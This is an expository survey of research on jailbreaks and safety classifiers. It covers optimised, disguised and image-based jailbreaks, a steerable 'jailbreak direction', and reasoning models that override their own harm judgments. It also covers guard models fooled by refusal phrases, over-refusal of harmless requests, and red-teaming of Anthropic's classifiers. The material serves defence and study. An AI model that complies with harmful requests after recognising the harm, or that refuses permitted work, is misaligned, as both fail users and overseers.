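How close a jailbreak is to the refusal boundary depends on which boundary is measured. Suppose two numbers, harm and refusal, summarise a prompt's activations. Harmless requests sit at (0, 0), refused harmful ones at (4, 4) and jailbreaks at (4, 0), and the model refuses whenever the refusal number exceeds 2. A probe trained only to separate harmless from refused requests would weight both numbers equally. Its boundary would run halfway between the two groups, where the numbers add up to 4, so the jailbreaks would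 lie exactly on it. Yet they are 2 units from the boundary that decides the model's behaviour, the same distance as the harmless requests.

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of plain and disguised requests, on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They then examined the reasoning behind unsafe answers. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model first classified the request as harmful in its reasoning and later overrode that judgment. For DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%. The paper breaks down the overrides for five models, and for each of them, more than half of the overrides relied on the argument that a warning was enough to make the answer acceptable. Most of the others relied on an innocent reinterpretation of the user's purpose.

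Another language model classified whether the reasoning had identified the harm, so these shares depend on its classifications. Written reasoning may also be a poor record of what determined the answer. Still, both these results and the activation studies indicate that many failures happen after some part of the model has detected the harm.

### Optimised prompts and small random changes

The best evidence that jailbreaks lie near the refusal boundary comes from prompts optimised by automated search. In *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, Chen (2026) compared 100 of these prompts with 100 harmless ones from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out chatbots. The comparison used Vicuna-7B-V1.5, an older open model based on Llama 2.

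The model converts each token into a vector of numbers before the first layer. Chen added the same random vector to every token of a prompt and measured how often the model still answered instead of refusing. The model answered harmless prompts almost every time, whatever the random change. Its answer rate for the optimised prompts was highest with no change and fell quickly as the change grew. Chen plots these averages as surfaces and gives no single score for the difference.

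Sensitivity to random changes is a stronger sign that a prompt is close to the boundary than sensitivity to an attack. Vicuna's token vectors have 4,096 numbers. If the boundary is roughly flat near the prompt, the same √n ratio applies as for a linear score, so a well-aimed shift that brings back the refusal can be about 1/64 as long as a random one. Otherwise, the boundary may curve tightly around the prompt. In either case, the optimised prompts occupy a narrow region, and the model refuses most inputs around it.

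The search for a jailbreak may explain this, because it starts from a request that the model refuses and only has to move that request across the boundary, much as the Carlini–Wagner attack does with images.

The experiment covers only one model and one type of attack, and the shifted vectors don't correspond to any real text. Chen identified refusals by looking for typical phrases, so a nonsensical reply counted as an answer, which could make the harmless prompts look more stable than they are. The experiment also supports a detector called Gradient Cuff, which flags prompts around which the refusal rate changes steeply. The detector did well against six types of attack, including role-play, but Chen averaged the results over all six, so the averages don't show whether role-play prompts are just as sensitive.

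These prompts are unusual even though they lie near the boundary. *Revisiting JBShield* measured how far the activations of optimised prompts lie from those of ordinary ones, using Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in each direction relative to the spread of the ordinary prompts. The median was 7.1 for optimised prompts and 2.7 for both harmless and plainly harmful ones, with very little overlap. The two results come from different experiments, but together they suggest that optimised prompts are close to the refusal boundary and far from all ordinary requests. The disallowed input with a raised z in the earlier two-measurement example was also near the boundary and far from ordinary inputs.

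### A separate region for jailbreaks with images

The best evidence against the near-boundary view comes from vision-language models, which accept images along with text. Such a model may refuse a harmful request as plain text but comply when an image accompanies it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, studied 3,000 harmless and 7,290 harmful inputs in LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B. The text of every harmful input was openly harmful.

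Of the two directions in which the activations varied most, one separated harmless from harmful inputs, and the other separated refused inputs from successful jailbreaks. The jailbreaks therefore formed a third group, like the points at (4, 0) in the example above. Linear probes distinguished the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers.

Wei and colleagues then defined a "jailbreak direction" from the average refused input to the average jailbreak. In the same layers, an input's position along this direction separated refused inputs from jailbreaks with an AUROC above 85% on five datasets. The directions they computed from different datasets and kinds of image had a cosine similarity above 0.7 in every pair, where 1 means identical. Fifty examples from each group were enough to estimate the direction.

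They also tested interventions on LLaVA. Removing the part of the image's effect that lay along this direction cut the jailbreak success rate on one dataset from 84.9% to 12.4%. Pushing refused inputs along the direction turned between 67.7% and 80.1% of them into jailbreaks. The direction therefore influences refusal for these attacks, although the success of the push also depends on its size.

It is less certain how distinct the region is. Some separation between refused inputs and jailbreaks is almost inevitable, because the activations come from just before the answer starts. The gap between jailbreaks and harmless inputs is more informative because the model answers both, but the two groups came from different datasets with different kinds of images, so the probe may have been responding to content, as with *INSEP*. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), a study of text prompts, found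 that harmful and harmless prompts became harder to separate when the harmless ones touched on sensitive subjects.

Wei and colleagues cite the safety warnings in many jailbroken answers as further evidence that the models detect the harm. But they identified the warnings by keyword, and their list includes phrases as general as "please note that".

A separate region can also be close to the boundary. When Wei and colleagues added more and more noise to the images, the shift along the jailbreak direction and the success rate both fell gradually. A continuous path seems to connect the two groups, and some jailbreaks presumably lie close to where it crosses the boundary. But the groups as a whole are well apart, so the jailbreaks as a group do not look like prompts that have barely crossed it.

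The models in the main experiments are also fairly old. With the same dataset and kind of image, attacks succeeded 84.9% of the time on LLaVA but 2.4% of the time on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. The result doesn't necessarily extend to text-only jailbreaks, and the defence that Wei and colleagues built on it doesn't stop those attacks.

### Disguised requests and dangerous actions

Saglam and colleagues studied text jailbreaks that wrap a request in a story or a hypothetical scenario. They used WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests in both plain and disguised form. In the last layer of the chat models they tested, plain harmful requests were far from plain harmless ones, and disguised requests were separate from both groups. Disguised harmful requests overlapped with disguised harmless ones.

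A disguise thus seems to move a request into a part of the space where plain requests are rare and a straight boundary separates harmful from harmless requests poorly. The activations still contain the information needed to separate them, since a small neural network that Saglam and colleagues trained on the activations of Llama 3.1-8B did so with an AUROC of 98.1%. But the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, so this doesn't show that the network would work on a new kind of disguise.

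Different kinds of jailbreak may also lie in different places. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) examined physical jailbreaks, which are instructions that sound innocent but would be dangerous if a robot carried them out. In Qwen2.5-3B, a boundary based only on text jailbreaks misclassified 163 of 600 examples, and one based only on physical jailbreaks misclassified 159. The paper concludes that physical jailbreaks are distinct and that a text-based direction covers them poorly. Combining the two directions still left 148 errors, so even together they describe this model's unsafe inputs poorly.

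### Competing objectives and safety training that falls short

These measurements show where some jailbreaks lie relative to the boundary, but not why the model fails to refuse them. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two reasons in 2023. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The second is that safety training generalises less far than capability. A model learns to read a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may be able to carry out a request written in a form it never learned to refuse.

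Only the second reason implies that jailbreaks are off-distribution inputs, at least relative to the safety training. It fits requests in ciphers or rarely used languages, which a model may understand but fail to refuse, even though it would refuse the same requests in plain English. A prompt that exploits competing objectives could consist entirely of ordinary sentences.

### Conflicts between norms

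In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière builds a philosophical argument on the idea of competing objectives. Developers try to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict. People sometimes resolve such conflicts by considering how much each norm matters in the situation, as when a doctor breaks a promise to prevent a serious accident. Millière argues that safety training gives a model no comparable ability. It strengthens separate tendencies to help and to refuse, and the wording of the prompt determines which one prevails. Developers can train a model to resist each known attack, but the resistance generalises only to similar prompts.

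Millière considers the conflict of norms to be the main cause of these jailbreaks. He gives three replies to the objection that models comply because they fail to recognise that the scenario is absurd. First, some successful prompts describe plausible situations, in which the norms would conflict even if everything the user said were true. Second, models can usually recognise an implausible story when asked about it directly. Third, a far-fetched story is generally not enough for a jailbreak by itself, although he accepts that it helps by taking the request outside the range of typical safety training.

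Another objection is that reasoning models can now weigh norms against each other before they answer. Millière acknowledges that OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4 on a jailbreak benchmark, but he gives examples in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning raises a safety concern and the model gives a harmful answer anyway. A few examples can't show how common this is, but the 93.7% Mao and colleagues report for R1 suggests it is typical of the model's failures.

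Mao and colleagues also reduced the problem by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on reasoning in which they had corrected the steps that led to unsafe answers. The average attack success rate over five safety tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, while the average score on four reasoning tests fell only from 85.8% to 84.9%. This counts against the view that fine-tuning can only patch individual prompts. Millière could answer that they trained the model to do what he says is missing, which is to base its decision on its judgment about harm. Attacks adapted to the retrained model would be a harder test of either view.

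### A statistical argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that vulnerability to jailbreaks comes from the range of possible answers. They divide a prompt into a concept, the information requested, and a query, the way the request is worded. An attacker can change only the query, so the request stays equally harmful.

For a given harmful concept, a model spreads its probability over n possible answers, some harmful and some safe. It is in the "harmful zone" if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. The threshold can be small, because someone who can ask repeatedly needs about 1/p attempts to get one harmful answer. Su and colleagues assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without removing them, and that an attacker can move the model's probabilities by a distance of up to ε towards the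 harmful zone. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − γ · [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))]

Here Φ(t) is the share of a normal distribution below t standard deviations, and a increases with the number of harmful answers. The factor γ measures how strongly safety training concentrates models in the region from which the attacker can't reach the harmful zone, compared with an even spread over all possible probabilities.

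In an example with 10,001 possible answers, 61 of them harmful, the threshold p is 1% and ε is 0.05. If we treat Su and colleagues' approximation for a as exact, a is about −4.0 and the term with ε adds 5. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least 84% when γ is 1. Once γ exceeds about 6, the bound is negative and gives no information about the attacker's chance of success.

Su and colleagues expect real models to be vulnerable because there are far more ways to write a harmful answer than developers can counter with safe examples. But safety training is meant to make γ large, and the theorem doesn't limit how large it can be. The theorem also concerns the whole range of models that a training process might produce, so it can't determine whether a single finished model is within the attacker's reach. The result depends heavily on the assumption that rewording moves the probabilities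 by ε, which would be zero for a model that ignored rewording entirely.

Su and colleagues used their argument to modify fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning penalises a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, which keeps some of the earlier version's harmful answers available. For harmful prompts, they instead penalised drift from how the earlier version would respond if the prompt included a safety reminder. The average attack success rate fell modestly, from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another, which is consistent with their argument. A score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

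This theory measures distance by the difference between probabilities of answers, so it doesn't predict where jailbreaks lie among prompts. Adding a few odd characters to a prompt might shift those probabilities much more than rewording it completely.

### Small perturbations and unfamiliar inputs

Jailbreak prompts optimised by automated search are the closest counterpart to small adversarial perturbations of an image. They keep the original request, and random changes to them quickly restore the refusal. They are also unlike ordinary text, so a detector could look for either the unusual text or the sensitivity to random changes.

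If Alexander Wei and colleagues are right about why ciphers and rare languages work, these jailbreaks move a request off-distribution. Saglam and colleagues measured a similar effect for stories and hypothetical scenarios, although harmless requests in the same form end up near the harmful ones. Jailbreaks with images also resemble off-distribution inputs more than small perturbations, because the image can move the activations far into a separate region. None of the studies above measured the distance from any of these jailbreaks to the refusal boundary as directly as Chen did for optimised prompts.

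Requests that bring norms into conflict in a plausible setting fit neither description. A student who asks for help with one side of a debate is making an ordinary request, but a small change of topic or detail can change whether a model should comply. Such a request may be borderline under the rule itself, and then the difficulty lies in the true boundary as much as in the one the model learned.

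## Errors on borderline requests

Few requests to a chatbot come close to the true boundary, so a classifier can do badly on borderline requests and still have a low overall error rate. Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 allowed requests touch on a sensitive subject, and that a classifier wrongly blocks 30% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It blocks only about 0.4% of all the allowed requests, but about three quarters of the ones it blocks touch on a sensitive subject. Researchers therefore test such requests separately.

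### Matched pairs and alarming words

Some tests use pairs of requests on one topic that differ only in intent. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) built 1,539 such pairs about politics, for a chatbot that should answer questions about an election but refuse to help with targeted manipulation. A mild example would be "What do the candidates say about bus fares?" and "Write a message to frighten pensioners into voting against the candidate who would raise bus fares". A model that refuses everything about politics makes no errors on the harmful requests but fails all the harmless ones, so the test needs a separate error rate for each type of request.

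Other tests use harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. They measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The best known is XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2024), which contains 250 safe prompts. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists several similar benchmarks. OKTest uses handwritten prompts, OR-Bench and PHTest use automatically generated ones, and EvoRefuse and FalseReject put more emphasis on difficulty.

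Nobody doubts that a chatbot may answer the question about the frozen program, so it is not borderline in the sense used so far. A model that refuses it has learned a boundary that extends far into the allowed set. In a well-made pair, by contrast, the true boundary runs between the two requests, and the pair tests whether the learned boundary does too. The test depends on correct labels. López-Ávila and colleagues generated both requests in each pair automatically from an existing harmful request, so a label is wrong whenever the generator failed to produce the intended kind of request.

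### Evidence that borderline requests are harder

A detector can appear accurate until it is tested on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *What Intermediate Layers Know* tested a detection signal that needs no training. The method estimates how uncertain a language model is about each next token of the prompt, using a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The prompt's score is the share of token-to-token steps at which this uncertainty falls, for the Llama and Qwen models, or rises, for Gemma.

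The table gives the average AUROC in percent against three sets of harmful prompts. The main harmless prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, and the harmless part of WildJailbreak. The other harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench and are designed to resemble harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless prompts from UltraChat and WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts from JailbreakBench |
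|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1 | 34.7 |
| Gemma-7b | 75.9 | 43.6 |

On the JailbreakBench prompts, the score for Llama and Qwen ranked a harmless prompt as more suspicious than a harmful one about two times in three. The signal evidently depends on how a prompt is written, which is also the paper's conclusion. According to the paper, most real users send routine requests, so the drop in performance doesn't imply many more wrongly blocked requests in normal use. A classifier trained on labelled borderline examples might also do better.

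Guard models are trained classifiers of this sort, usually fine-tuned language models. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 43% of them safe. The guards made very different trade-offs. Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe prompts at a much higher rate than they wrongly admitted unsafe ones, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and GPTSafeGuard did the opposite. PolyGuard-8B kept both error rates fairly low, wrongly blocking 9.11% of safe prompts and wrongly admitting 9.58% of unsafe ones. Most guards did worse on answers than on prompts. The most balanced guard on answers, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, wrongly blocked 14.76% of safe answers and wrongly admitted 10.60% of unsafe ones.

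These results are weak evidence on whether errors gather near the true boundary, because the safe prompts in TRACE are ordinary conversations from chatbot logs. Some of the worst errors were on text that looks nothing like an ordinary request. The F1 score combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that are flagged. PolyGuard-8B's F1 score was 91% on all prompts but 5% on those in which a cipher or other encoding hid the request. Borderline requests are therefore one weak point among several, and neither study measured how error rates change with distance from the true boundary.

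### The refusal-cue shortcut

A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program is reacting to the word "kill" instead of the request. Guard models can make the same kind of mistake when they allow a request they should block because of its wording.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two datasets that developers use to train guards that check a model's answers. WildGuardMix labels all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests "unharmful", and GR-Train labels only 114 of 19,750 refusals "harmful". But an answer can include refusal phrases and still contain harmful material. The datasets contain almost no such answers, so a guard trained on them may learn to treat refusal phrases as proof that an answer is harmless. Feng and colleagues call this the refusal-cue shortcut.

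Researchers tested nine guards by adding a refusal phrase to harmful answers. For WildGuard-7B, trained on WildGuardMix, at least one of three phrases changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful on 37.7% of the harmful answers, compared with 0.7% for three neutral sentences. The effect was much weaker in two guards trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it, where safe answers also include explanations of the danger and offers of other help. Refusal phrases changed their verdicts on about 5% of harmful answers, hardly more often than neutral sentences did. These results are consistent with the training data causing guards to rely on refusal phrases, but they don't prove it, because the nine guards also differ in other ways.

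Any reasonable reviewer would label these answers without hesitation, so the error is in the learned boundary. It has the same cause as the oversized weight on z in the earlier two-measurement example. When refusals and harmless labels almost always occur together, the training examples can't determine how much weight the classifier should give to wording and how much to content.

In seven of the guards, Feng and colleagues identified and switched off the internal components most involved in the shortcut, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total. On average, the share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the F1 score on unaltered answers fell only from 75.3% to 75.0%. The guards could still recognise real refusals. The researchers did not adapt the test phrases to the repaired guards, so the results don't show how well the repair would withstand an adaptive attack.

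### What moving a threshold can do

A developer who sees too many wrongly blocked requests can raise the score at which the classifier blocks. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and the scores of all the requests follow the two normal distributions from earlier, with variance 1 and means of −2 for allowed requests and +2 for harmful ones.

| | Block scores above 0 | Block scores above 1 |
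|---|---|---|
| Allowed requests wrongly blocked | 22,748 | 1,350 |
| Harmful requests wrongly admitted | 2 | 16 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 0.4% | 5.9% |

Moving the threshold from 0 to 1 changes the decision only for requests with scores between 0 and 1. About 21,400 of these are allowed and 14 are harmful. A threshold admits every request that scores below it, so the developer can't admit the 21,400 without also admitting the 14. The stricter threshold is worth keeping only if admitting one more harmful request is worse than blocking about 1,600 allowed ones.

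To reduce both errors, the developer needs scores that separate the two groups better. If the mean for harmful requests were 3 instead of 2, a threshold of 1 would still block 1,350 allowed requests, but it would admit only 2 harmful ones.

Because harmful requests are so rare in this example, most blocked requests should have been allowed, whichever threshold the developer picks. The same would happen with PolyGuard-8B. Of the prompts it flagged in TRACE, 92% were unsafe, but more than half of all TRACE prompts were unsafe. If its error rates stayed the same on the 1,000,000 requests, it would catch 90 harmful requests and wrongly block about 91,000 allowed ones, so only about one in a thousand blocked requests would be harmful.

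### Training on both halves of a pair

López-Ávila and colleagues tried to improve the separation itself by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on political requests. They first taught it to refuse harmful ones. To get these refusals, they instructed the model to refuse each request and kept the answers that WildGuard classified as such. A single attempt failed for 8,009 requests, nearly 20% of the total, and discarding these might have removed the hardest examples. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 79.

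Training on the more complete set raised the model's refusal rate on harmful political requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. On other subjects, the average share of unsafe answers across three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, so the general improvement in safety may come from the model refusing almost anything suspicious.

In another comparison, the researchers added to the training data about 5,000 harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. On these, the training penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The model then refused 4.16% of the harmless requests in the test pairs, down from 32.94%, and 87.72% of the harmful ones, down from 91.88%. This means it answered 443 more harmless requests and 64 more harmful ones.

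This trade-off is much better than a higher threshold would probably have achieved. If the scores for harmless and harmful requests follow normal distributions with equal spread, the original refusal rates put the two means 1.8 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold to cut refusals of harmless requests to 4.16% would then have cut refusals of harmful ones to about 54%. The new rates correspond to a separation of 2.9 standard deviations, so the added examples seem to have changed the learned boundary's shape as well as its position.

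The evidence covers one topic and mainly one model, with a single random seed. The training and test pairs came from different source prompts but the same generator, and López-Ávila and colleagues had not fully checked for near-duplicates. The model may have learned patterns in the generator's output that don't appear in what real users write.

The source of the answers to harmless requests also affected over-refusal. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside dataset with the model's own checked answers, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but the rate of unsafe answers rose slightly.

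### Choosing a small set of examples

Li and colleagues built a much smaller training set of 2,400 examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless ones that look harmful. They chose the harmful half with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's activations into many features, some of which people can describe. One feature, for example, is active on text about biological weapons. They kept the features that were active more often on harmful requests than on general instructions, then repeatedly picked the request that added the most new features per word.

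For the harmless half, a language model rewrote requests until a guard model flagged them. The same language model, in a separate role, checked that they were still harmless. A professional reviewer accepted 91% of 200 sampled requests and rejected the rest as harmful or not alarming enough.

The table compares training sets for a model based on Llama 3.1. The percentages are averages over several benchmarks.

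| Training set | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 harmful requests | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 2,400 harmless requests that look harmful | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| 1,200 of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 examples of both kinds | 10.8% | 28.5% |

Training on only one kind of request mostly reduces one error while increasing the other, much as moving a threshold does. Training on the mixed set reduces each error slightly less but avoids a large increase in the other. It also does slightly better than training on WildJailbreak, using less than 1% as much data.

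The results behind these averages differ widely between benchmarks. On XSTest, the model trained on the small mixed set refused 34.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 6.4% for the model trained on WildJailbreak. On FalseReject, the mixed-set model refused 10.5% and the WildJailbreak model 48.7%. Li and colleagues modelled their rewriting procedure on the one used to create FalseReject, so their training prompts may resemble that test more than they resemble XSTest. A good result on one set of borderline requests is weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

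### Steering answers away from a filter's threshold

When a filter checks a model's answers before users see them, developers can train the model to write answers that are easier to classify rather than change the filter's boundary. However, developers often train models so that the filter blocks fewer of their answers. Ball and Haupt (2025) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this tends to gather answers near the filter's threshold, where the filter makes the most mistakes. The argument is plausible because answers that barely pass still reach users, but they did not measure how close answers were to the threshold after such training.

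Their case against answers near the threshold rests on a short calculation. Let t be the probability that an answer is unsafe, and assume that the filter estimates it correctly and blocks the answer if t is at least τ. An answer that the user sees has a benefit u and an expected harm t. A blocked answer costs λ if it was in fact safe, which has probability 1 − t. The expected value of an answer is therefore

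u − t if t < τ, and −λ(1 − t) if t ≥ τ

With u = λ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the value is 0.95 at t = 0.05 and 0.55 at t = 0.45. It drops to −0.45 at t = 0.55, where almost half of the blocked answers are safe, and rises to −0.05 at t = 0.95. Training that lowers t from 0.95 to 0.55 therefore reduces the value from −0.05 to −0.45, even though the answers become safer.

Boundary Guidance, the method Ball and Haupt propose, trains the model by reinforcement learning. The reward adds a usefulness score from another model to a safety term that is lowest at t = 0.5. (The formula printed for the main experiment would reward clearly unsafe answers more than clearly safe ones. It probably omits a −1, since the paper describes the reward as continuous and the formula is continuous only with that correction.)

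Ball and Haupt trained four models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using Llama Guard 2 as the filter, and had GPT-4.1 rate the results on 1,000 test prompts. Average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell for all four models, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B. Helpfulness changed little, and the only two statistically significant changes were improvements. When they removed the usefulness score from the reward, the smallest model began to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40 on a scale from 1 to 4. The safety term alone does not discourage refusals, because they are easy for a filter to classify.

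More worryingly, the safety term gives a clearly unsafe answer the same value as a clearly safe one, on the assumption that the filter will catch it. Ball and Haupt also tried rewarding clearly unsafe answers whenever the filter flagged the user's request as unsafe. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models because the filter missed some of these answers. Helpfulness fell for all four, partly because the filter blocked many more answers.

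Ball and Haupt acknowledge that Boundary Guidance needs a filter that is more accurate far from its threshold. Adversarial examples show that a classifier can be confidently wrong, and training against a filter could lead a model towards answers that the filter confidently misjudges. They used Llama Guard 2, which adds to this concern because it was among the guards that wrongly blocked far too much in TRACE. Boundary Guidance also can't help a classifier that checks requests, because the developer doesn't control what users write.

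### When people disagree about the label

All these error rates depend on the assumption that each request has one correct label. For some borderline requests, the text leaves out a fact that determines the label, such as who owns the locked car. For others, people know all the facts and still disagree about what the rule should allow.

López-Ávila and colleagues call the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information "a normative deployment choice". A campaign office might want a chatbot to write persuasive messages that a school's civics tutor should refuse. Llama Guard 3's elections category covers only false information about how elections work. Passing the request to frighten pensioners would be correct under that rule, but an error in a chatbot meant to refuse manipulation. More training on the same labels wouldn't fix this, because the guard has learned a different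 rule.

Benchmarks can hide such disagreements. In TRACE, three language models labelled each text and the majority decided, so a vote of two to one counts the same as a unanimous one. People labelled a text only if no model in the majority had supported its verdict with an exact quotation. According to the resulting labels, GPTSafeGuard was wrong both to flag a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice and to pass crude sexual humour in a comic story. Reasonable reviewers might disagree about either case.

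A guard's scores may also differ between datasets because the datasets use different labelling rules. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained a guard to compare a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt before deciding. The version trained on WildGuardMix had an F1 score of 88.9% on WildGuardMix and 69.3% on ToxicChat. The version trained on ToxicChat had 73.8% on WildGuardMix and 83.7% on ToxicChat. The datasets differ in their kinds of prompts as well as their labels, so the scores alone don't show how much of the gap comes from a failure to generalise and how much from a change of rule.

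If 70% of reviewers would block a request and 30% would allow it, any classification will conflict with the judgment of at least 30% of them. Developers could distinguish such cases from learning errors by having several reviewers label each request independently, using the same written rule. If the classifier's output differs from a label all the reviewers agree on, it has probably learned the boundary badly. Where the reviewers are split, the developer can clarify the rule, ask the user for the missing facts or refer the request to a person.

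## Safety classifiers trained on both sides of the boundary

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, writes a "constitution" listing permitted and restricted kinds of content before it collects any labels. Language models then use the list to generate training examples of both kinds. The disallowed examples can rule out boundaries that would put disallowed content on the allowed side.

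### From a written rule to a threshold

The constitution in the main automated test covered chemical weapons. It restricted help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the chemicals that an international treaty controls most strictly. It permitted school chemistry, cooking and water purification. It also permitted harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as forging an identity card, so Claude's own safety training, rather than this classifier, has to deal with those.

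Building the classifiers took four steps.

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse, wrote requests for every category on the list, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model filtered out accidental refusals.
2. Automated transformations multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or putting them into the form of known jailbreaks. Each new version kept the label of the original.
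3. The developers fine-tuned one language model to classify requests and another to classify answers. They also added ordinary harmless text to the training data.
4. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongly blocked requests. For example, the system could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs.

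The transformations serve a similar purpose to adversarial training. Listing them requires no measure of distance, which suits text, but it provides no guarantee about alterations that aren't on the list.

The request classifier's instructions also require it to flag any conversation it can't understand and any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the content. This sets a conservative boundary for one kind of off-distribution input, but it also blocks people who only want to play with ciphers.

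The answer classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once its score passes the threshold. Harmful text can still reach the user before then, as happened in 1.17% of cases in a test on 10,000 attacks.

### The automated test of 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,681 attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The attempts used transformations absent from the training data, and the researchers kept only prompts that worked on a helpful-only model. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only its safety training, 86% of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's 2026 summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also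 raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

This is good evidence that the classifiers generalise to new disguises for known questions. It is weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who adapts to them, because the set of attacks was fixed, although some had been designed to get past classifiers. Sharma and colleagues also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, which may make the result look slightly better than it should.

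The percentages depend heavily on how researchers select the attacks. On a random sample of prompts from human testers who had attacked an earlier prototype, the success rate was 14% for the model with safety training alone and 0.5% with the prototype's classifiers. Even the helpful-only model gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only 16% of these prompts, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers.

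### What coverage of the boundary adds

Classifiers trained on more data caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of wrongly blocked requests. More kinds of transformation generally helped too, as did larger classifiers. Classifiers built from a model with general safety training did worse than those built from a model without it, probably because the general training had already taught the model a broader idea of harm than the constitution's.

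The most informative experiment removed the examples generated from the permitted half of the constitution but kept the ordinary harmless text. Including the permitted examples improved the detection of jailbreaks by over 40%. Although they contain no jailbreaks, they help the classifier give allowed requests lower scores, so it can use a lower threshold without exceeding the limit on wrongly blocked requests. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, a threshold of 0 wrongly blocks 2.3% of allowed requests and catches 97.7% of harmful ones. If a badly trained classifier gave allowed requests a mean score of 0 instead of −2, the threshold would have to rise to 2 to stay within the same limit, and the classifier would catch only half of the harmful requests.

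Sharma and colleagues divided the permitted categories into harmless chemistry, harmless requests about other subjects and harmful requests about other subjects. Removing any of these groups made the classifiers worse, so covering only the region next to the restricted topics was not enough.

The developers had a model invent new attacks and harmless counterparts. Many of the counterparts were so similar to restricted content that their labels were unreliable, so the developers did not use this data to train the chemical-weapons classifiers. López-Ávila and colleagues, however, greatly reduced over-refusal using harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. The two results are compatible if near-boundary examples help only when their labels are right. Anthropic still lists targeted examples of where the boundary lies as a possible improvement.

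The classifiers also wrongly blocked requests much more often near the restricted topic. They blocked an extra 3.4% of real conversations about chemistry, roughly nine times the rate for all conversations. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test of scientific expertise. These figures come closer than the guard-model comparisons to showing that errors increase towards the true boundary. However, some of the GPQA errors may have occurred because the questions are harder to understand, as larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of them at the same level of robustness.

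### People attacking the prototype

The prototype was much stricter than the system in the automated test and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to find one. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six.

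Anthropic later wrote that its bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues report only an apparent one, which they traced to a software fault that let text through after the classifier had flagged it. The two accounts may describe different stages of testing.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many correct steps. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a 50-step process in which each step succeeds 95% of the time with an unguarded model. Their assumptions about the best participant imply that the classifiers lower this rate to 77%, which reduces the chance of completing all 50 steps by a factor of about 36,000. They present this only as an illustration, because it assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody can correct a mistake by asking again.

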